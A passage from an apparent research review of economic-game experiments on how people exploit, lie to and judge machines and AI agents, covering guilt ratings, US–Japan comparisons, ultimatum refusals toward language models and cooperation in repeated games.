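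This result is compatible with the Prolific experiment because the two designs answer different questions. Von Schenk and colleagues varied the beneficiary and found that naming one restores most of the lost generosity. In the 2025 experiment, the agent always represented a human, so the comparison shows that people still exploit an agent that represents someone, but not whether they would exploit it more if it represented no one. The one-shot result is also consistent with a small remaining penalty. Researchers would need about a thousand players in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap of six percentage points, so a finding of no difference does not rule out a gap that small.

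The repeated games are harder to reconcile with only six points. Players in the Prolific experiment made 30 separate decisions without learning how any of them turned out. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players see how the agent responds, and may come to think more about the program's next move than about the person it represents. They may also suppose that a machine is less likely than a person to hold a grudge. Either would weaken a beneficiary's protection as players got used to the agent, though neither experiment tested this.

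### How clearly people need to know about the loser

The beneficiary can have some effect even when people know almost nothing about them. In the Prolific experiment, telling people that a person would receive the machine's money raised sharing, even though that person was another participant with no name, face or story.

A vaguer reminder may have little effect. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a division, and the points lost value over time. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", although all 2,234 participants in the analysis were people and none knew their own label. Some groups read that some of the players might be AI agents. Others read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent, which implies that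 a person would receive whatever the agent won.

In groups with both labels, "AI" players earned an average of £0.73 a round and "Human" players £0.88, a difference of about 18%. The gap was 16 pence when players thought of the AI as independent and 15 pence when they thought it acted for a person. Godazgar and colleagues had predicted a smaller penalty when the AI acted for a person. They found little evidence of this, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

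Their players had to work out that a person would lose money, whereas the Prolific instructions stated who would get it. In bargaining, unlike in a dictator game, a player may also offer an AI less because she thinks it will accept less, whoever it represents.

People can treat others unequally even when they know who benefits. In *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, Kube (2026) studied all-human groups in which some members were allowed to consult an AI. Knowing that others might do so reduced contributions in a public goods game and effort in a weakest-link game, where the lowest effort in the group determines how well everyone does. Participants felt more distant from members who might use AI, but they also expected less of them, so distrust probably explains some of the decline.

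Designers have good reason to state who bears the loss, but much less evidence about whether a more personal appeal would work better. None of these experiments compared a plain statement with a photograph, a name or a message from the person who stood to lose.

### A delivery robot, a robotaxi and a purchasing agent

A pedestrian who blocks a delivery robot for fun wastes its operator's time and may leave a customer with a cold dinner. Because neither the operator nor the customer is there, the pedestrian can assume that nobody loses, like a player who hasn't been told who does. A notice on the robot that someone is waiting for the order would make that assumption harder to keep, though the evidence for this comes from games played for small sums of money, not from encounters with robots on the street.

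The notice might not be enough if the same trick works on the robot every day. The University of Turku's *Are you willing to steal from a robot?* describes studies in which people imagined a shop cashier charging them too little. They were more dishonest with a robot cashier that learned slowly from its mistakes than with one that learned fast. With a human cashier, the speed of learning made no difference. The shop lost money in every version, so the robot's slow learning must have mattered for some other reason. Customers may have seen no point in reporting an error that the robot would repeat.

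When a driver cuts off an occupied robotaxi, the passenger loses time and may be thrown forward by the braking. The company loses some of its fleet's time, and the cars behind have to slow down too. The passenger resembles the uninvolved participant in the Prolific experiment, who did nothing in the game but was affected by the result. Drivers should therefore show an occupied robotaxi more consideration than an empty one, though somewhat less than a car with a human driver, provided they know that someone is inside. If the windows are dark or it is night, a driver in a hurry can tell herself that the taxi is empty. A lit "occupied" sign would remove that excuse, but it would also show everyone which taxis are empty, including those on their way to a waiting customer.

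A purchasing agent buys things for a person or a firm, so the seller knows that somebody will pay for a bad deal. The bargaining experiment suggests that this knowledge does little to protect the buyer, and that most of her loss will come from worse terms rather than missed deals. "AI" players were part of 84% of final agreements and "Human" players of 88%, and Godazgar and colleagues attribute only 29% of the earnings gap to this difference. The other 71% came from worse terms in the deals that "AI" players joined, and the gap persisted even in deals that all three players accepted. A buyer who checks only whether her agent completes its purchases would therefore miss most of her loss. That loss could also exceed 18%, because the "AI" players were people who could hold out for more, while a purchasing agent that always yields would accept the first price.

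## Measuring how people judge their own conduct

Choices alone don't show how players judge their own conduct, so researchers also use emotion ratings, fairness ratings and norm elicitation.

Players give *emotion ratings* right after seeing the outcome of the game, scoring how guilty, happy or angry they feel, for example from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very"). If people report less guilt about exploiting a machine than about doing the same to a human, the machine's loss evidently troubles them less, but the ratings do not show why. Someone may feel no guilt because she thinks her choice was fair, because she thinks it was unfair but hurt nobody, or because she is preoccupied with her winnings. People can also feel guilty without having done wrong, as when a player wins by the rules and feels sorry for the loser.

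Fairness ratings distinguish a player who sees nothing wrong with keeping everything from one who admits it was unfair and doesn't mind. But a player who has just kept the money has a motive to call it fair. People who didn't play can rate the choice without that motive, but their ratings don't show how the player judges herself.

In *norm elicitation*, researchers might describe the second player's choice in the Trust game and ask a group of people to rate it from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate". Each person earns a bonus if her rating matches the most common one in the group. Half the group rates the choice as made against a human, and the other half as made against an AI. The difference between the two average ratings shows how much more the shared norm permits against a machine. But because people earn the bonus by matching others, the method can't show whether any one person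 agrees with the norm or thinks of it when she plays.

Most of the evidence is about guilt, which leaves open whether people think that what they did was fair.

### Guilt towards humans and machines

De Melo and Gratch (2015), in *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines*, separated two feelings that unequal outcomes can produce. A player feels envy when her partner comes out ahead, and guilt when she has put herself ahead at her partner's expense. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016), in *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*, linked the lack of guilt toward machines to exploitation. Indifference to machines should have reduced envy as well as guilt. People seem to compare themselves with a machine, but mainly when they are losing to it. That would fit the finding that people pay to punish unfair algorithms as often as unfair humans.

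However, *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* reviews a brain-imaging experiment in which people received unfair offers in the ultimatum game. The anterior insula, a region associated with negative emotions, responded more strongly when the offer came from a human than when it came from a machine. So people's displeasure at being treated badly may also be weaker with machines, even if it doesn't disappear.

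The Reciprocity game gives a cleaner measure of guilt, because a player who takes the whole prize takes it from a partner who has just been kind to her. Of the players who did so, 28 had a human partner and 40 had an AI. Karpus and colleagues asked about several feelings and found the starkest difference in guilt (*p* = 0.0003). Their test statistic implies that a randomly chosen player who exploited a human would report more guilt than a randomly chosen player who exploited an AI about 73% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

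The true difference in guilt between exploiting a human and exploiting an AI is probably larger than the reported one. Only players who took the whole prize could report guilt about it, and those who expected to feel worst had presumably split it. Players split the prize about twice as often with a human as with an AI, so those who exploited a human were probably less prone to guilt than those who exploited an AI, yet they still reported more of it.

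### The United States and Japan

The 2025 comparison by Karpus and colleagues tested whether people exploit machines everywhere. The researchers recruited the Japanese players through Yahoo! Crowdsourcing Japan between June and August 2021 and paid each 50 yen, plus up to 200 yen depending on the game.

| Share who cooperated | United States, with a human / an AI | Japan, with a human / an AI |
|---|---|---|
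| Trust, first player | 74% / 78% | 68% / 79% |
| Trust, second player | 75% / 34% | 66% / 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% / 36% | 41% / 42% |

The contrast between the American and Japanese results comes mostly from second players in Trust. For them, a regression estimates the ratio of the American gap between human and AI partners to the Japanese gap at 3.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 10.6), where 1 would mean equal gaps. For Prisoner's Dilemma players who expected cooperation, the ratio is 1.8 (0.5 to 5.9), which points the same way but could easily be chance.

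Karpus and colleagues found that Japanese players exploited machines less than Americans did. Their abstract calls this exploitation "absent" in Japan, but the experiment can't establish that Japanese players treated machines and people exactly alike. When the researchers pooled second players in Trust with Prisoner's Dilemma players who expected cooperation, 61% of the Japanese cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. The researchers calculated that a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap that small.

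After the game, players rated six feelings from 0 to 6. The averages below are for those who had defected on an AI that cooperated.

| Feeling about having exploited an AI | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Angry | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Disappointed | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Happy | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Victorious | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Relieved | 4.5 | 5.1 |

Americans who had exploited a human reported an average guilt of 1.5, which is near the bottom of the scale but about twice the average for those who had exploited an AI. If we again picked one person from each group at random, the one who had exploited a human would report more guilt about 63% of the time. In Japan, players felt much the same about exploiting either partner. Those who exploited an AI felt moderately guilty but also very happy.

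Every Japanese average in the table is closer to the middle of the scale than the American one, but probably not because Japanese participants simply avoided extreme answers. Karpus and colleagues looked at games in which both sides had cooperated and found the Japanese just as ready to use the ends of the scale. The word "guilty" may not be equally strong in both languages, though.

The guilt ratings can't prove that Japanese players cooperate with machines to avoid feeling guilty. Players gave the ratings after the game, but only guilt that a player expects beforehand can keep her from defecting. Some may have talked themselves out of feeling guilty by then. The ratings also come from the players who defected despite any guilt they expected.

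Karpus and colleagues did not randomly raise or lower the guilt that players expected and then watch what they did, so their data cannot show that guilt causes cooperation. People in the two countries differ in language, economic circumstances and many other ways, and the American data were about two years older, from before the pandemic. The researchers mention that Japanese players may worry more about their reputation, even in front of a machine, or may more readily imagine a person who gains or loses by the machine's performance. Either could make them feel guiltier and cooperate more, without the guilt causing the cooperation. The researchers also had no hypothesis about emotions before they collected the data. They did correct for having tested six emotions, but the difference between the countries in how far guilt depends on the partner is shaky, because its *p*-value rises from 0.031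 to 0.072 once the analysis accounts for age, gender and other background.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined whether guilt helps explain how people treat machines at the checkout. Across three studies, people were less inclined to report a checkout error to an AI or a self-checkout machine than to a human cashier, and the less humanlike they found the machine, the less inclined they were. Lower guilt statistically accounted for the difference. The studies ruled out some other explanations, including the perceived likelihood of detection and empathy, whereas Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues attributed the defections in their repeated games to a lack of empathy. But Giroux and colleagues measured guilt rather than assigning it, so their analysis cannot establish that lower guilt caused the difference. Participants also only said whether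 they would report an error, which did not require them to give up any money.

### Lying to a machine

Experiments on cheating use real money to measure conduct, and some vary who receives the false report while keeping the victim the same. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results. Each winning toss they reported paid 2 Swiss francs, about $2. Nobody could check the reports, and the researchers promised in the instructions not to ask any questions afterward.

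Some students reported to an experimenter in a Skype call without video, and others by text chat. A third group filled in an online form. A fourth called an automated system that used recordings of the experimenters' voices.

Honest students would report about half their tosses as wins. If students misreport a fraction *m* of their losing tosses, and nobody lies to their own cost, the share of reported wins is

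*p* = 0.5 + 0.5*m*, so *m* = 2*p* − 1

| How students reported | Tosses reported as wins | Losing tosses misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a person, 2013 / 2014 | 53.5% / 54.0% | 7% / 8% |
| Text chat with a person, 2013 | 55.9% | 12% |
| Call to an automated voice, 2014 | 60.1% | 20% |
| Online form, 2013 / 2014 | 62.0% / 61.3% | 24% / 23% |

Students lied about three times as much on the form as in a call to a person. Speaking or typing made little difference, and neither did giving the machine a familiar human voice. Pooled across the groups, students misreported 9% of losing tosses with a person and 22% with a machine. A summary of this research by the University of Michigan School of Information reports these figures as the percentages who cheated, but they don't match the proportion of students who lied.

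The same research team paid in every group, so a belief that nobody loses when the listener is a machine can't explain the extra lying. The human listener also had to accept whatever the student reported, so both listeners were yielding.

In a second experiment, Maréchal and colleagues let 380 new participants choose between the call and the form after everyone had reported ten tosses under identical conditions. About half chose each channel, but people were about four percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had reported earlier. If people can choose whom they deal with, a yielding machine may attract a disproportionate number of opportunists. Experiments that assign partners at random would then underestimate how much people exploit it.

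The pattern extends to other kinds of rule-breaking. *Evading the algorithm* (Mutzner, Oberhauser and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to evade taxes and violate norms when dealing with a computer.

### Suffering, sacrifice and reproach

The simplest explanation is that a machine has no feelings to hurt. Karpus and colleagues reason that if people cooperated only because they were reluctant to hurt others, nobody would have qualms about exploiting a machine that feels nothing. Yet a third of American second players repaid the AI's trust. Some of them may have acted from habit, but the explanation does not account for them. It also does not easily explain how the Zurich students behaved, since the experimenter on the phone lost nothing personally when they lied.

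The contrast between countries gives some support for this. Karpus and colleagues cite a study in which people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain, and more willing to treat them as targets of moral judgment. But they also cite a review of 50 studies, which found that people in Japan and Korea view robots less positively than people in several Western countries do. Nobody has measured both these beliefs and the choice to exploit in the same players.

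Karpus and colleagues suggested another explanation, that people see no sacrifice to repay when a machine cooperates. If so, the difference in guilt toward human and machine partners should be largest where the partner's sacrifice is most obvious. The difference was larger in the Reciprocity game than in the combined Trust and Prisoner's Dilemma results (73% of pairings against 63%), though these were different people playing different games.

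The experiment by von Schenk and colleagues tests the idea better, but its result gives the idea little support. Their machines all made decisions in the same way, yet players rewarded a machine's kindness only when they knew that a person received the money it earned. It apparently mattered to players that a kind move cost somebody money, and it seems to have mattered less whether the mover had struggled with the decision.

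The Zurich results fit best with a third explanation, that a machine cannot think badly of anyone. If students lied more freely to machines because they didn't have to worry about the impression they made, the difference should appear in reports that look suspicious, and it did. An honest student has a 5.5% chance of eight or more wins. Of the students who reported to a person, 8.4% claimed that many, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins, which don't look suspicious, were about equally common in both groups. Maréchal and colleagues also asked 156 people to imagine reporting to the person or to the automated voice, and these people cared far less about leaving a good impression on the machine.

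*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which people cheated less in front of a robot or an avatar that showed awareness of the situation than they did alone, even though it could not intervene. In the study's own experiment, either a human or a machine could detect and punish participants who lied. Participants cheated about as much with the machine as with the human when the rules for checking were clear, but more with the machine when the rules were vague. A machine may therefore not need to seem human to deter cheating if people can foresee how it will respond, but a machine that always yields does not respond in a way that deters it.

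Reproach can't fully explain the results of the economic games, because the human partners were anonymous strangers who could not complain either. Players could still imagine a stranger seeing the result and thinking badly of them, which may be enough to produce guilt. Few people would imagine a program doing the same, which would explain why American players felt guiltier about a human they would never meet than about a program.

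None of the three ideas explains everything. People share more when a person stands to lose and lie less when a person is listening, but the experiments that establish one effect barely test the other. The idea about sacrifice has the least evidence. A maker who wants people to treat a machine better has more reason to show them who loses, or to have the machine visibly register what they did, than to persuade them that it struggled with its decision.

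### Asking whether it was fair

There is little direct evidence on whether people think it fair to take advantage of a machine. Karpus and colleagues asked exploiters how they felt, not whether they had behaved fairly. They do cite, as tentative, a study in which people in China rated mistreating automated vehicles in traffic as more acceptable than mistreating human-driven ones. This is evidence that some people apply a looser standard to machines, rather than just feeling less bad about breaking the usual one. But the participants may still have considered mistreating automated vehicles unacceptable, and people who excuse rude driving in a questionnaire haven't necessarily judged their own.

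Giroux and colleagues offer a reason why the standard might be looser. They argue that people see dealings with a machine as an exchange, in which each side looks after itself, and dealings with another person as closer to a relationship in which people owe each other consideration. On this view, a customer who keeps quiet about a machine's mistake breaks no rule and has nothing to feel guilty about. Their studies measured guilt and the intention to speak up, but not whether people apply different rules to machines, so that part of the explanation remains an assumption.

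Paid guesses have also been used to measure what people expect others to do. Maréchal and colleagues offered their 156 respondents a bonus for accurately predicting the coin reports. The respondents expected an average of 7.3 wins out of ten with the automated voice and 5.9 with a person, but the real averages were about 6.0 and 5.4. So people think that others lie to machines a good deal, and more than they actually do. But people can expect a behaviour without approving of it, so norm elicitation would have to ask the same people what others consider appropriate.

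The answer would affect what a maker should do. If people agree that exploiting a machine is as wrong as exploiting a person but feel it less strongly, a well-timed reminder could bring their conduct closer to their own standard. If they see nothing wrong with taking a machine's turn at the junction, they have no such standard to be reminded of, and the maker would have to change what drivers gain by taking it.

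## Measuring how people judge the machine's conduct

People who excuse themselves for taking from a machine may still object when a machine takes from them. They can complain in a questionnaire without giving up any money, but a responder in the ultimatum game who objects to an offer has to give up money to refuse it.

Suppose a proposer has £10 to divide and offers the responder £2, keeping £8. If she refuses, neither gets anything, so she pays 25 pence for every pound he loses. Refusing an offer of £4 would cost her more, at 67 pence for every pound he loses. A responder who cared only about her own earnings would accept any offer above zero, so a refusal shows that she cares about something else enough to pay for it.

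Researchers can show a participant one offer at a time, or ask her in advance for the lowest offer she would accept, called her *minimum acceptable offer*. If her minimum is £4 from a person and £5 from a machine, she is £1 stricter with the machine and would reject a £4 offer from it that she would accept from a person.

Researchers can't tell from a refusal alone why a responder turned down £2 out of £10. She may dislike ending up with less than the proposer, or she may be angry with the proposer. Researchers can hold the division constant by having humans and machines make the same offer, but who loses the £8 when she refuses may still depend on which of them made it. If nobody receives the machine's share, refusing punishes nobody, so she may see no point in refusing and accept the £2 even if she thinks the offer is unfair.

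### Fewer refusals for a computer

Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned people's brains as they responded to fair and unfair offers. Players refused unfair offers from a computer less often than unfair offers from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, summarise the explanation that a computer's low offer is less insulting because a computer has no agency or intent. A computer without intentions has formed no opinion of the responder, whereas a person who makes a low offer has decided that she deserves no more or will put up with it, and she can answer him by refusing.

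Insult can't be the only reason players refuse unequal offers. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* points out that players also rejected many of the computer's unequal offers, even though no other person would have received the larger share. Players may have refused the computer less often because it had no intentions, or because it earned nothing for anyone and so there was nobody to punish.

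### When a language model decides for someone

More recent experiments use language models, and the model often acts for a person who keeps the money. For *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues recruited 2,905 people online to play five two-player games. In each pair, an early version of ChatGPT could decide for one player, who still received whatever it earned. In four of the six groups, the other player gave one answer in case the human decided and another in case ChatGPT did. The table compares these answers for the 1,936 people who gave both.

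| Player's decision | If a human decides for the partner | If ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned after being trusted, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Minimum acceptable offer, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

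The first five rows show how people treated ChatGPT, and only the last shows what they demanded of it. The difference in that row is tiny, as if one person in twenty had raised her minimum by one unit and nobody else had changed theirs. Chance alone would rarely produce even this difference in such a large sample (*p* = 0.027), but a difference this small would seldom change whether two people reach a deal.

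Distrust explains some of the other rows. Participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4), whereas the players studied by Karpus and colleagues expected about as much cooperation from either. The participants were wrong about ChatGPT's cooperation, since it cooperated every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. In the ultimatum game it offered more than people did and accepted lower offers, yet participants asked slightly more of it than of a human proposer. They received no feedback between games, so they could not have learned how it played.

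Dvorak and colleagues found no clear evidence that people blamed a partner for delegating to ChatGPT and treated it worse as a result. In some groups the partner chose whether ChatGPT took over, and in others chance decided. A combined measure of generosity across the games was 0.53 when the partner had chosen to delegate and 0.55 when chance had decided, a difference that could easily be random variation. Participants also considered open delegation fairly appropriate.

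In the remaining two groups, players gave a single answer without knowing whether their partner had delegated. They treated this unknown partner much like a human in every game, even though they expected others to delegate and partners in these groups handed 41% of their decisions to ChatGPT. The possibility of facing a machine was therefore not enough to make people less generous.

A yielding machine may benefit less from doubt about whether it is human. Dvorak and colleagues showed 647 other people pairs of decisions, one by a human and one by ChatGPT, and paid them for identifying ChatGPT's. In most games they did no better than guessing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they were right 56% of the time, because ChatGPT always cooperated and people sometimes did not.

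### More refusals in one experiment, no difference in others

*Inequity aversion toward AI counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025) gives more direct evidence of strictness. In its experiment, people played the ultimatum game repeatedly. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) report in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* that players refused offers giving them the smaller share more often when an AI made them than when a human did, and refused offers giving them the larger share less often. According to Niszczota and Antoniou, players also reported more negative emotions after the AI's unfair offers.

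Both differences work in the player's favour, since she objects more when the AI takes the larger share and less when it gives her the larger share. But when the game is repeated, she also has a selfish reason to refuse. If she expects the AI to raise its next offer after a refusal, turning down £2 now may earn her £4 later, and her refusals would reflect good bargaining as much as indignation.

Fu and colleagues did not find that people were stricter with the AI in their own experiment at the University of Osaka. They had 78 people bargain over 100 points for ten rounds, with either a new human partner each round or the language model GPT-5.4. One player made an offer. The other could refuse it and make a counteroffer, but would then receive only 40% of her agreed share. Players accepted 85.3% of unfair opening offers (those below 50 points) from humans and 86.0% of those from the AI.

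GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 points almost every time. A player could not gain by refusing it, because even if she then won all 100 points, she would keep only 40. Some players still gave up points to object, about as often as players facing unfair humans did. In all 18 refusals of the AI's unfair offers, the player's own counteroffer would have given her fewer points than the offer she refused, compared with 11 of the 15 refusals of human offers. Almost any refusal of a 40-point offer loses points, so this difference does not show that the AI made people angrier.

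With only 26 people in each condition, the study could have missed a true gap of ten percentage points in either direction. A larger difference appeared in a third condition, where the AI's earnings could help determine another participant's pay and players accepted 97.6% of its unfair offers. Refusing would have taken money from a person who had done nothing wrong. However, players had to work this out from the payment rule, under which their own pay might depend on what an AI earned in someone else's game. Anyone who misread the rule as giving them a share of their own opponent's points would also have had a reason to accept.

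In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues also found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. It generally made no difference whether the algorithm imitated people, maximised its own gains or came without an explanation.

### What people consider appropriate for a machine

Niszczota and Antoniou used norm elicitation to test whether people apply a different standard to the same offer. They asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate every way of dividing £10 in the dictator game. Half rated a person's choices, and half rated the choices of a language model to which a person had delegated the task. Another 1,505 people, in the United States, rated how appropriate it is to refuse each possible offer out of $10 in the ultimatum game.

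The researchers scored the four possible answers from −1 ("very socially inappropriate") to 1 ("very socially appropriate"), with neighbouring answers 0.67 apart. The averages below come from their regression models.

| Amount out of 10 | Giving it: human / language model | Refusing it: from a human / from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 / −0.85 | 0.48 / 0.39 |
| 2 | −0.42 / −0.59 | 0.32 / 0.28 |
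| 4 | 0.18 / −0.03 | −0.02 / 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.78 / 0.58 | −0.36 / −0.30 |
| 8 | 0.24 / 0.18 | −0.56 / −0.41 |
| 10 | 0.13 / 0.20 | −0.58 / −0.41 |

People did not expect a language model to give more than a person in the dictator game, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They rated an equal split the most appropriate choice for both. As the researchers had predicted, people rated the model's choices lower than a person's at every amount from £0 to £7, especially the selfish ones. They rated giving £4, for example, as slightly appropriate for a person and about neutral for a model.

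The norms therefore differ for the same division, but not only because people are stricter about selfishness in a machine. The rating for an equal split also fell by 0.20, almost as much as the rating for giving £4. This suggests that people dislike having a machine make the decision at all, even when it divides the money fairly. *For What It's Worth* (2022), by Erlei and colleagues, provides similar evidence from 480 people in a version of the ultimatum game where responders chose whom to bargain with. Many preferred a human to an autonomous AI, even when that cost them money.

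The wording of the dictator game may have added to the difference. A person had delegated the task, but the instructions said that "the LLM" would receive the £10, and listed what the LLM and the other participant would each get. Raters who took this literally were comparing a person who keeps £6 with a program that keeps £6. That could explain why nearly twice as many people thought giving away the whole £10 was the most appropriate choice when the model divided the money as when a person did.

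In the ultimatum ratings, the researchers expected people to be less willing to let a language model refuse an offer on someone's behalf, but found no clear difference. They also expected people to approve more of refusing a model's offers than a human's, especially low ones. Approval of refusing the model's offers was higher overall, but only because of generous offers, from $6 to $10. For low offers, no difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing eleven amounts.

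People considered it inappropriate to refuse an $8 offer from a model, but less so than to refuse it from a human. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people object when a model gives away too much of the money belonging to the person it represents. But refusing the offer doesn't protect that person, who then loses the remaining $2 as well. Turning down a generous offer may simply seem less rude when it comes from a machine.

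### Why the old and new results differ

One possible reason is that the newer machines act for somebody. The computer in 2003 earned nothing for anyone, while ChatGPT earned money for the partner, which gave responders someone to punish. But players in Osaka refused the AI less often when a person might benefit. Both results could be explained if people punish a beneficiary who is responsible for the offer and spare one who isn't. In that case, players should have been harsher with partners who had chosen ChatGPT than with partners who were randomly assigned it, but Dvorak and colleagues found no clear sign of this across the games as a whole.

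A language model may also seem to have intentions. Someone who has asked ChatGPT for advice might take its low offer as a considered judgment, and Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people now react to such offers with emotion as well as calculation. Yet GPT-5.4 is a much later model than the ChatGPT in the 2025 experiment, and players in Osaka, most of whom used ChatGPT regularly, refused its unfair offers no more often than a human's. A better test would keep the program and the offers the same and change only whether the program seemed to have chosen them.

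The older computer's being a fixed program does not seem enough to explain the difference either. Niszczota and Antoniou describe the machines in both the 2003 experiment and the one by Borthakur and colleagues as unsophisticated, but players refused the 2003 machine less often than they refused a human, and the other machine more often. Ozkes and colleagues also found no difference in how people reacted to the types of algorithm they tested.

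The beneficiary has the best experimental support of the three explanations, because Fu and colleagues varied it directly and refusals fell. However, that result shows people becoming more lenient, so it can't explain why they would have become stricter. The conflict between the results may also be smaller than it looks, because the rise in minimum offers was only 0.05 out of 10 and the higher refusal rate comes from a repeated game in which refusing could benefit the player.

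### Strict with the machine, lenient with oneself

A double standard has two parts, and norm elicitation could measure both. Let *R*(human, machine) be the average rating of a human who keeps £8 and leaves a machine £2, and define the other ratings in the same way:

strictness = *R*(human, human) − *R*(machine, human)

leniency = *R*(human, machine) − *R*(human, human)

In the dictator ratings, strictness is −0.42 − (−0.59) = 0.17, about a quarter of the distance between two neighbouring answers. Leniency can't be calculated from these ratings because Niszczota and Antoniou did not ask about a person who leaves a machine £2. To measure both, researchers would have to show the same people all three cases and tell them who receives the machine's money.

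Dvorak and colleagues measured both how people treated ChatGPT and what the same people demanded from it. Players returned about 8% less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them. As responders, they demanded about 1% more from it. They lowered the standard for their own conduct much more than they raised it for the machine's. Their lower offers to ChatGPT may only mean that they expected it to accept less. These figures are averages, so they don't show whether the players who returned less also demanded more.

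The players in Osaka, who both made and received offers, were lenient towards themselves but not strict towards the machine. Those facing the AI offered it an average of 38.2 points, compared with 41.7 for those facing a human, but they were no more likely to refuse unfair offers. Participants in the experiment by Wang and colleagues showed the same pattern. They rated the helpful agent fairer than people rated their human partners, but still cooperated with it less.

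People can also hold a machine to the same standard as a person and blame it differently. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz described a missile strike that would stop a terrorist attack but might kill a child, and asked people what a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI should do. The share who favored launching the missile was 83% for both the pilot and the AI, and 80% for the drone. But people blamed the pilot more than the AI for cancelling the strike. Malle and colleagues think the commanders' approval of the strike gave the pilot an excuse for launching and made cancelling harder to justify, while people saw the AI as less bound by the chain of command.

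When a machine divides money unfairly, people may blame it less than they would blame a human. In four experiments with 2,425 participants, *AI-induced indifference* found that people who received an unfair allocation from an AI were less likely to act generously towards others afterwards than those who received one from a human. In the first experiment, they were less willing to pay to punish an unfair human in an unrelated decision. The researchers attribute this to people blaming the AI less, which weakened their wish to punish any unfairness. People who pay to punish an unfair algorithm, as Dolan reported many do, may therefore be objecting to the division without blaming the machine for it.

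## Checking whether exploitation survives repeated play, conversation and groups

Many of the experiments so far gave people a single choice about a partner they would never meet again and could not talk to. But a commuter meets cars from the same driverless fleet every morning, a seller may haggle with an automated purchasing agent by message, and four cars can reach a junction at once. When people meet a machine repeatedly, it can retaliate for what they did last time. Talking lets both sides promise to cooperate before they choose. In a group, people often can't see who did what, and the harm from a selfish act is spread across everyone instead of falling on one partner.

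### What retaliation does to the sums

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players earn 30 points in a round if they cooperate and 17 if they defect. A player who defects alone earns 37 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting on a cooperator therefore gains 7 points in that round, but if the other player retaliates, each later round of mutual defection loses 13 points compared with mutual cooperation. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, so the game lasts five rounds on average and nobody knows which round is the last.

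As in the earlier ten-round example, constant defection earns more than cooperation against a machine that always cooperates, but less against one that retaliates. Suppose the machine plays *grim trigger*, cooperating until its partner defects once and then defecting for the rest of the game. A player who always defects earns 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later one, for an average total of 105 per game, compared with 150 for a player who always cooperates. The 45-point difference was worth £3.60 in this experiment.

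The threat works only if the two are likely enough to meet again. If the game continues with probability *d*, cooperating with a grim-trigger machine pays better than always defecting when

30 / (1 − *d*) > 37 + 17*d* / (1 − *d*)

which is true when *d* is above 0.35. A driver who will probably never see a particular car again has little to fear from its memory, unless the whole fleet remembers her.

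A player may also doubt whether her partner will cooperate at all. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger with probability *q* and otherwise always defects. She earns an average of 150*q* + 68(1 − *q*) if she plays grim trigger herself, and 105*q* + 85(1 − *q*) if she always defects. Grim trigger earns her more on average once *q* is above 0.27. Greed alone therefore can't explain why someone would keep defecting against a machine that retaliates. She must either distrust it a good deal or not realize that it will retaliate.

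### What a machine does and what people think it is

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, set out to build an algorithm that could form lasting cooperative relationships with people. They compared 25 existing algorithms across a wide range of two-player games, and one called S++ performed best. It chooses among a set of simple strategies, some of which propose a way of sharing the gains and punish a partner who departs from it. S++ also has an *aspiration level*, the average payoff it counts on getting. It considers only strategies that could reach this level, follows one of them for *m* rounds, and then adjusts:

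new aspiration = λ<sup>*m*</sup> × old aspiration + (1 − λ<sup>*m*</sup>) × average payoff in those rounds

λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the algorithm learns. A partner who keeps defecting lowers the algorithm's payoffs and therefore its aspirations.

S++ cooperated well with copies of itself but not with people. Across four games, it and its human partners reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds, and people did not cooperate consistently with each other either. Crandall and colleagues then gave the algorithm a set of messages for announcing its plans and responding to its partner's. They tested this version, called S#, in three studies with 220 participants and 472 games.

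In the last study, 66 volunteers played three games, including Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was human. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the algorithm S#. S# usually did what it had proposed and rarely abandoned cooperation once both sides had settled into it. Many human players broke their word or defected on a cooperating partner, and the defections almost always lowered their own earnings.

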